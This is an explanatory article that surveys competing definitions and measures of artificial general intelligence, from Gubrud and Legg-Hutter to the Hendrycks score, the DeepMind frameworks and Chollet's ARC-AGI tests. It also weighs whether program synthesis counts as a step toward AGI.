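# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether program synthesis is a step toward it

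## What do AGI and program synthesis mean, and why are they discussed together?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. Both goals date from the 1950s. People now discuss them together because language models have produced the broadest gains in machine ability so far and have also become a leading tool for writing programs. Machines that write programs may be on the way to AGI, but people who say so mean several different things by it and disagree about what AGI is.

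The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems, which do one kind of thing, such as translating, predicting the shapes of proteins or playing a game. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines AGI by an ability that narrow systems lack, that of applying what they have learned to other tasks. A narrow system can still be powerful. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, from September 2026, the science writer George Musser gave the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, by contrast, were barely articulate but general.

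The breadth of a machine's abilities is separate from its skill at any one of them, and the term AGI, read literally, covers only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, reads it roughly that way. He argues in Musser's article that AGI arrived with language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Most people who use the term require more than breadth. Agüera y Arcas complains that some now mean a machine far more intelligent than any person, or a conscious one.

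### Where the term came from

The founders of AI wanted machines that could think for themselves. Over the following decades, according to an IBM explainer, researchers built machines for particular jobs such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting. By the 1990s the original goal had become slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, who continued to pursue it, told Musser that if you even talked then about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

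The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a discussion of arms races. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, warned that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. Gubrud called the machines that would do the automating "advanced artificial general intelligence". He defined them as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people can use in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The definition explicitly does not require consciousness. Gubrud cared about whether a machine could replace a human brain in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

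Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI", but that implied that other AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, was weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book came out in the mid-2000s and the name spread. Some years after Legg's suggestion, somebody pointed out to Goertzel that Gubrud had used the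 term first.

Gubrud coined the term for machines that could take over human work, while Goertzel's circle coined it for a research goal, versatility, that most of their field had stopped pursuing. Both ideas survive in the definitions people use today, but a machine could satisfy one without the other. For example, it might take over a great deal of paid work and still be slow to learn anything unfamiliar.

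AGI is commonly defined as a system that "matches or exceeds people at any intellectual task", but nearly every term in that definition is disputed. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will be completely general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. IEEE also lists as open questions whether AGI needs a body, whether it must learn from as little experience as people do, and whether the ability to replace workers is the right criterion. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies as AGI.

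### Models, rewards, agents and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the outputs improve. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Doing this well takes grammar and, as Musser notes, considerable knowledge of the world. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

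Reinforcement learning is one method for this later training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distinguishes learned rewards, which come from human preferences or another model's evaluation, from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests or the answer matches the known one.

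Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. A computer can run the function on a thousand lists and award 1 if every output is in order and 0 otherwise, without anyone reading the code. The check must be well designed, because a function that always returns an empty list would also pass this one. Programming suits this method unusually well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, observes that software is generally straightforward to evaluate because one can run it and see whether the tests pass. By contrast, the quality of a research report depends on what the reader needs it for, and experts may disagree about it.

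A language model on its own responds to one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. To make it act, engineers wrap it in software that calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output, feeds the results back and decides when to stop. This software is the harness, in the broad sense of the word, and the model and harness together make an agent. For instance, a coding agent reads a project's files, edits one, runs the tests, gets an error message and tries again.

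A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes reported issues from popular Python projects and counts a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that passed before. Scores need careful reading because models vary from run to run and tasks can be faulty. A system that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). When a leading model scores zero over many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model. One of Anthropic's own models was marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better than the expected answer.

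A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, reports that scores on the same set of problems could differ by 37 percentage points depending on this software. A reported score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness used.

### Program synthesis

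Program synthesis is the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a specification. The specification describes what the program must do, but not how it must do it. It may be a logical formula, a set of input-output examples, a demonstration or a request in ordinary language. For example, given the pairs 2 → 5 and 4 → 17, a synthesizer might return *x*² + 1.

It might also return 6*x* − 7, which fits both pairs. Adding the pair 3 → 10 would rule that out. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, name such ambiguity about what the user wants as one of the problem's inherent difficulties. Another is the number of candidate programs, which grows exponentially with program size. *Narcissus* (2026) notes that checking a candidate against the examples takes little computation, while finding one that passes takes a lot. These difficulties may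 be why program synthesis has been, as Gulwani and colleagues write, "the holy grail of Computer Science" since AI began.

Program synthesis is appealing, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025), because a person can tell the computer what they want without writing instructions for how to get it. Language models take this further by letting the person say it in an ordinary sentence. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) adds that the quality of the program then depends on how specific and clear the sentence is. There is some disagreement about whether a language model that writes code is doing synthesis in the older sense, and the answer depends partly on whether anything checks the result.

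### Four meanings of "a step toward AGI"

Someone who calls program synthesis a step toward AGI could be making any of four claims. The claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The boldest claim is that writing programs is part of what general intelligence *is*. On this view, a person who works out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle has found something much like a short program that explains the examples, and a machine that could do the same for any puzzle would already have part of general intelligence. Supporting this claim requires a theory of why intelligence should take that form, and experiments on problems that are new to the system. If the claim is right, systems that search for programs should do better on those problems than systems that don't. The number of companies using coding tools is not evidence for or against it.

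A more modest claim is that learning to program improves other skills. Practice at code could make a model better at law or at planning a journey even if intelligence has nothing program-like about it. Testing this causal claim requires a controlled comparison between two models trained alike, except that one gets code and the other gets an equal amount of something else. Both are then tested on tasks that involve no programming. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar argument about language. He suggests that predicting words is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. This argument doesn't automatically apply to code, because it depends on how much a model must know about the world to predict ordinary text, and predicting most programs plausibly requires less of that knowledge.

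Another idea is that skill at programming is a *sign* of general ability, whether or not it contributes to it. Evidence for this would be that, across many systems, those that program better also do better at unrelated tasks, including ones their developers never trained them for. One reason for caution is that programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go without being much good at anything else. Another is that verifiable rewards may let developers train programming much harder than skills with no automatic check. A model's programming could then be far better than its other abilities, which would make it a misleading sign of general ability.

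Finally, programs written by AI may help people to build AGI. *Nanotechnology and International Security* described a version of this idea in 1997, in which AI systems with human levels of knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own improvement. The current claim often assumes less, because a system well short of human breadth might still speed up AI research by writing enough of the software for it. This could hold even if the other three claims are all false, just as a calculator can help an engineer design a better computer without being an early form of one. The evidence has to come from AI research itself, particularly from which parts of the work still need people. IEEE cites an assessment that current systems depend on people to formulate the problem, choose the system's design and prepare the training data. If those are the slow parts, faster programming won't help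 much.

Whether program synthesis is a step toward AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. By Gubrud's standard, a machine that can replace programmers is partway there, because programming is some of the work that otherwise needs a human brain. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, wants a system that is much more compact than a person, has read far less and learns much better. A model that became an excellent programmer by absorbing an enormous amount of code might be no closer to that. If Agüera y Arcas is right that AGI arrived with the first large language models, program synthesis can only be a step beyond it.

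## Does AGI mean matching people at every intellectual task?

AGI is usually described as a machine that matches or exceeds people at any intellectual task, but the same machine could qualify under one interpretation of this description and not under another. For example, a system might prove new theorems as well as the best mathematicians, write clear prose and answer questions on any school subject, but retain nothing from one day to the next. An insurance office that used it would have to explain the claims procedure again every morning, and after a month the system would be no better at the job than on its first day.

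### Which tasks, which people and which system?

The theorem prover passes if "intellectual task" means the sort of problem that appears in an exam, but fails if it includes learning a job. It also matters whether a system must manage every task or only most of them. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) contrasts Microsoft's description of AGI as matching human performance at "all tasks" with Google's description of it as matching human performance at "most cognitive tasks". A single failure disqualifies a system under Microsoft's wording, while Google's requires someone to count tasks, which have no natural unit. If learning on the job is one item on a list of a hundred, the theorem prover can do 99% of the list, but if every office job is a separate item, the same weakness makes it fail most of them.

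A definition could compare the machine with the best person in the world at each task, a random person or some kind of average. Fletcher and Khan note that some discussions even compare it with humanity as a whole. No individual would count as generally intelligent by that standard, since nobody is both the best surgeon and the best translator. If the standard is the median adult, the theorem prover's mathematics looks even more impressive, but the prover still falls short at the office job, which a median adult can learn.

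Early predictions about thinking machines included physical work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, forecast machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in the article that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Some researchers still include the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of several kinds of reasoning, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would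 get 50%.

Reliability can also affect whether a system counts as matching people. Suppose an insurance claim takes twenty steps and the system gets each step right 98% of the time. It will complete about 67% of claims without an error (0.98²⁰). A clerk who is right 99.5% of the time will complete about 90%, although the two would look nearly identical on a test of single steps. Speed matters too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. The usual description also leaves out cost, so a machine that matched people at everything for ten times their wages would satisfy it, even though hardly any employer would want one.

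Finally, the answer depends on what counts as the machine. Suppose an engineer gives the theorem prover a file in which it writes down each day's instructions, and which it rereads every morning. It might then process claims quite well, but arguably it has learned the job only if the file counts as part of it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and because a bare model's results wouldn't represent the product in use. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence one attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral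 one.

### The older tests

Before people drew up long lists of abilities, they proposed single tests. In Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The theorem prover might pass this test if the conversation lasted an hour but fail if it resumed the next day. The coffee test, which Scientific American says people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree.

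In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Instead of a separate program for each job, he wanted researchers to build systems that could learn jobs and be taught them, which the theorem prover cannot do. Later definitions of AGI based on paid work resemble his test, though many drop the preference for teachable systems.

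Passing a single-task test is better evidence of broad ability in a person than in a machine. Somebody who can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen can almost certainly set a table and answer the door, but a company could build a machine that passed the coffee test and did nothing else. Mitchell makes the same point about the bar exam, where a machine's score doesn't imply that it can do what a person with that score could do. This is a good reason to test many abilities directly, as the newer frameworks do.

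### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid of performance and generality. The performance levels are "No AI", "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. This is a much harder standard than the median of the whole population.

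The generality axis has only two values, narrow and general. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow, while Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as general but only at the emerging level. The theorem prover reaches the virtuoso level as a narrow system, but its level as a general system is less clear, because the tasks for general systems explicitly include learning new skills. As Scientific American noted, the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human level on each. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

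Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel offer a finer scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They grade generality in several steps, from a system for one specialised task to one with the breadth of a person, and treat it as separate from autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. A finer scale can place the theorem prover between a chess program and a person, but someone still has to decide which step counts as AGI.

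The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 rates a system on ten cognitive faculties rather than on a single scale. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give a system a range of tasks for each faculty, ideally ones it could not have seen in training, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting cognitive profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

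Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles: a system might fall below the human median on at least one of ten faculties, exceed it on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so the theorem prover would fit the first profile however good its proofs were.

Fewer than half of adults score above the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were independent, only about one adult in a thousand would do so (1/2¹⁰). The true share must be higher, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. A machine that "matches the median person" on every faculty is more evenly capable than most people.

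So far this is a plan for measurement. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are missing for much of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The theorem prover fails on one of these faculties.

### A definition with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each of them. The paper also scores real models. The comparison is with one educated person, since a standard drawn from the combined skills of all educated people would be superhuman. Physical skills don't count, and neither does specialised know-how that employers value.

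The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it using factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten machine abilities from the rest. Each is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

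| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
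| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The points come from narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the adaptation point. In one test of adaptation, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each move was right.

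The zeros for memory storage reflect the same problem the theorem prover has. One sample task is to format a balance sheet to match a new standard that came up earlier in the week. Developers often get around this weakness by putting a lot of material, such as all of a project's code, into the text the model reads at each step. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and say it fails for work that takes days or weeks of accumulated context. They would probably say the same about the notes file in the insurance office.

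Hendrycks and colleagues intend the definition as a collection of tasks for people to try on a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and they accept that graders might reach different totals. In August 2026, the project's web page still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that the researchers regard continual learning as the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others. One of them, Adam Khoja, estimated a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

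This definition rests partly on psychology and partly on the researchers' own choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several AGI definitions, credits the psychological theory with fixing the list of abilities from outside, so that nobody with a stake in the verdict can revise it. But the researchers had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to treat memory, what weights to use and how to combine the scores. None of those decisions follows from the decades of data on people, and some could change a verdict.

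### Where programming fits

Programming is not one of the ten abilities, nor one of the narrow abilities listed under them. Mathematics counts for a tenth of the score, and reading and writing together count for another tenth. A system could score 100% without being able to write code, and getting better at programming would not directly raise its score. The omission follows from using well-educated adults as the standard, since most of them cannot program.

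On this definition, program synthesis can only be an indirect step toward AGI. Practice at coding might improve a model's planning or induction, or programs written by AI might help researchers solve the memory problem. Induction is the part of the score most similar to program synthesis, since it involves finding a rule that fits some examples, but it accounts for only 4 points out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the importance of an AI that could do all AI research by itself, but they give it a separate name, "Recursive AI", and think it might arrive before or after AGI.

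Burnell and colleagues divide programming among several faculties. Understanding code falls under perception, producing it under generation, knowledge about coding under memory, learning a new programming language under learning, and working out an algorithm under problem solving. On their account, a good programmer needs many of the faculties at once. A model's success at coding is therefore evidence about several of them, but not much evidence about others, such as social cognition. A profile of the model across all the faculties would show any weakness there.

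### What an average can hide

A system that scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on storing memories, as an improved theorem prover might, has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they use this same example to warn that a system with a high total could have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Even the 95% in Khoja's forecast could come from nine perfect scores and one of 50%.

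Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants the total itself to reflect such weaknesses. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, and Fourati thinks general intelligence doesn't work that way, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory. His alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

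AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and for very large negative values it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, against 27% and 58% for the arithmetic means he started from. (His figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the current one.)

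The stricter averages behave very oddly near zero. If the system with nine perfect scores improved its memory from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from zero to 63%. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Without the constant it would be zero, and a smaller constant could bring it as close to zero as one liked, so the 16% depends heavily on an arbitrary number. He also observes that his 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so a rough match between them is weak evidence.

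Fourati is right, I think it is fair to say on the example alone, that a plain average flatters a lopsided system.

A simpler remedy is to require a minimum score on every ability, as Burnell and colleagues in effect do with the human median. The theorem prover then fails because its memory score is too low, and nobody has to decide how to weigh memory against theorem proving.

### Is there a human level to match?

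All these measures compare machines with people, but *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed meaning. People differ in culture, education and the tools they have, and there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them or method for adding up the results. Majumdar also denies that people are general in any formal sense. They do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at some tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

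He proposes instead that any claim of AGI specify four things: a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and practice. Without them, he says, the claim is undefined rather than false. For example, the theorem prover's average performance may be excellent if learning a new job makes up 1% of its tasks, but will be poor if such learning makes up half of them.

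Majumdar also argues that even with all four things in place, a small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict, because it may bring in more tasks that the system fails. The size of the effect depends on what counts as a small change. If performance on each task runs from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01, which would overturn only a narrow pass. Slightly rewording every task could lower the average far more, since the system might do worse on all of them. Majumdar also shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The same is true of almost any question about what programs do, including whether a program always sorts lists correctly, but programmers still find testing useful.

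These arguments work against the one-sentence description of AGI, but they are much weaker against definitions that specify the people and the tasks. Similarly, "taller than the average adult" is meaningless until somebody says which adults, but usable after that. Burnell and colleagues name a population and propose to measure it. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is more vulnerable, because its "well-educated adult" is an ideal. By their own account, a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies.

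Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same changeability makes them poor at long-term planning. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adds that intelligence tests reflect what a culture currently values. Schoolchildren now learn the basics of programming, which would have been unthinkable a few centuries ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than the adults of that time.

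Hendrycks and colleagues use people as the standard because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is reasonable if "general" means as broad as a person, and Goertzel never claimed that any real intelligence could be more general than that in every respect. People can learn an enormous variety of jobs, and a machine that could do the same would be remarkable whatever it was called. But Gopnik's worry about conflicts between abilities remains. If quick learning and steady planning conflict, a human mind is one compromise among many, and a capable machine might lose points for making a different one.

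## Does AGI mean learning new skills as efficiently as people do?

Some researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns rather than by what it can already do. A system that can prove theorems but fails to learn an insurance job would miss only one or a few items on a list of abilities. If intelligence is the ability to learn, that failure matters more than the system's skill at proving theorems, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training.

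### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, later worked out a mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They took the common idea to be that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything the agent can deal with in turns: the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It might be a game of chess or a bet on two coins. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work them out from what happens. Its universal intelligence is

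Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. *E* contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because usually no program much shorter than the full list of results can produce them.

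The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with every extra bit, so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the second gains about 0.031 from the pair. If the results were reversed, it would gain about 0.001.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

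Legg and Hutter's measure gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue excels at chess, a fairly complex environment, but does badly nearly everywhere else. They rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of what it has seen and done, and usually repeats whichever action has brought the most reward. Because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, they also wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The scale therefore has no obvious point at which AGI begins.

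Nobody can compute the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that a definition should capture the concept while tests approximate it. A test could, for instance, generate random environments and try the agent in each. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without ever finishing.

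A more serious problem is that program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, but even a few bits can change the weights enormously. If the 5-bit environment needs 15 bits on another machine while the 10-bit one still needs 10, the first goes from counting 32 times as much as the second to counting 1/32 as much. Legg and Hutter expected that choosing between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Hutter, who co-invented the measure, concluded with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it is "entirely subjective".

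The preference for simplicity has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It's hard to see why doing well in a complex environment, such as an insurance office, should count for almost nothing.

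### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

Universal intelligence also makes no deduction for knowledge that designers build in. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that such knowledge is one of the main things a measure of intelligence has to control for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, but a chess program may rely entirely on what its programmers learned.

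Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula multiplies this by the value placed on the task, accounts for how often the system learns it successfully, and averages over a chosen range of tasks. It uses Kolmogorov complexity to define prior knowledge, experience and difficulty. The solution is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and prior knowledge is the share of its information that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. Information it fails to learn the first time counts again if it is repeated. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that performed perfectly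 in practice. It is zero if the behaviour that worked in practice also works in the test.

For example, two systems learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. Their skill and the value of the game are both 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and their prior knowledge is 0.2. One system needs 0.4 units of experience, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs 1.0 units, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. They play equally well, but the quicker learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A third system whose programmers had built in a complete strategy would score about zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

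Chollet gives simplicity a different role than Legg and Hutter do. He doesn't regard finding the simplest behaviour that worked in the past as enough for intelligence, because that behaviour may discard information that turns out to be useful later. In one of his examples, a system sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short program that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1 (true). A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

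Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. People are good at learning the kinds of things people do, and he would measure machines over the same range. His formula, like the older one, can't be computed, but it suggests a practical comparison: choose tasks that both systems can learn, fix a level of skill, make sure they start with similar knowledge, and see which needs less practice. Chollet presents his definition as one that researchers can use, not as the only correct one.

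### From grids to games

In the same paper, Chollet presented a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and must construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. In one task, the first grid shows a symmetrical pattern with a piece missing, and the second shows the completed pattern. The answer must be exactly right, and Chollet allowed three attempts. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

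To make comparisons between people and machines fairer, the tasks rely only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for assumptions that people seem to be born with. These include that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things pursue goals, that small numbers can be compared and added, and that shapes have insides and outsides. The tasks contain no words or cultural symbols, not even arrows.

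ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning or several interacting rules. An average task takes a person about 30 seconds in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet wrote in 2019 that a typical person could solve most of the original tasks without training. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) made large-scale testing of people one of the new version's goals. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a talk that his team tested over 400 people in person in San Diego, according to AI Engineer's summary. ARC Prize (2025) reported that each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, which doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

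ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. An easy first level lets the player discover the controls, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. To check that the games differed, the developers treated two as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a rough practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

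The score depends on how many actions the player needs in a game it hasn't seen before, including those spent finding out how the game works. For each level, the scorers divide a human action count by the machine's and square the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%, so blind trial and error earns very little. Later levels count for more, and the scorers cap the credit for beating the human baseline.

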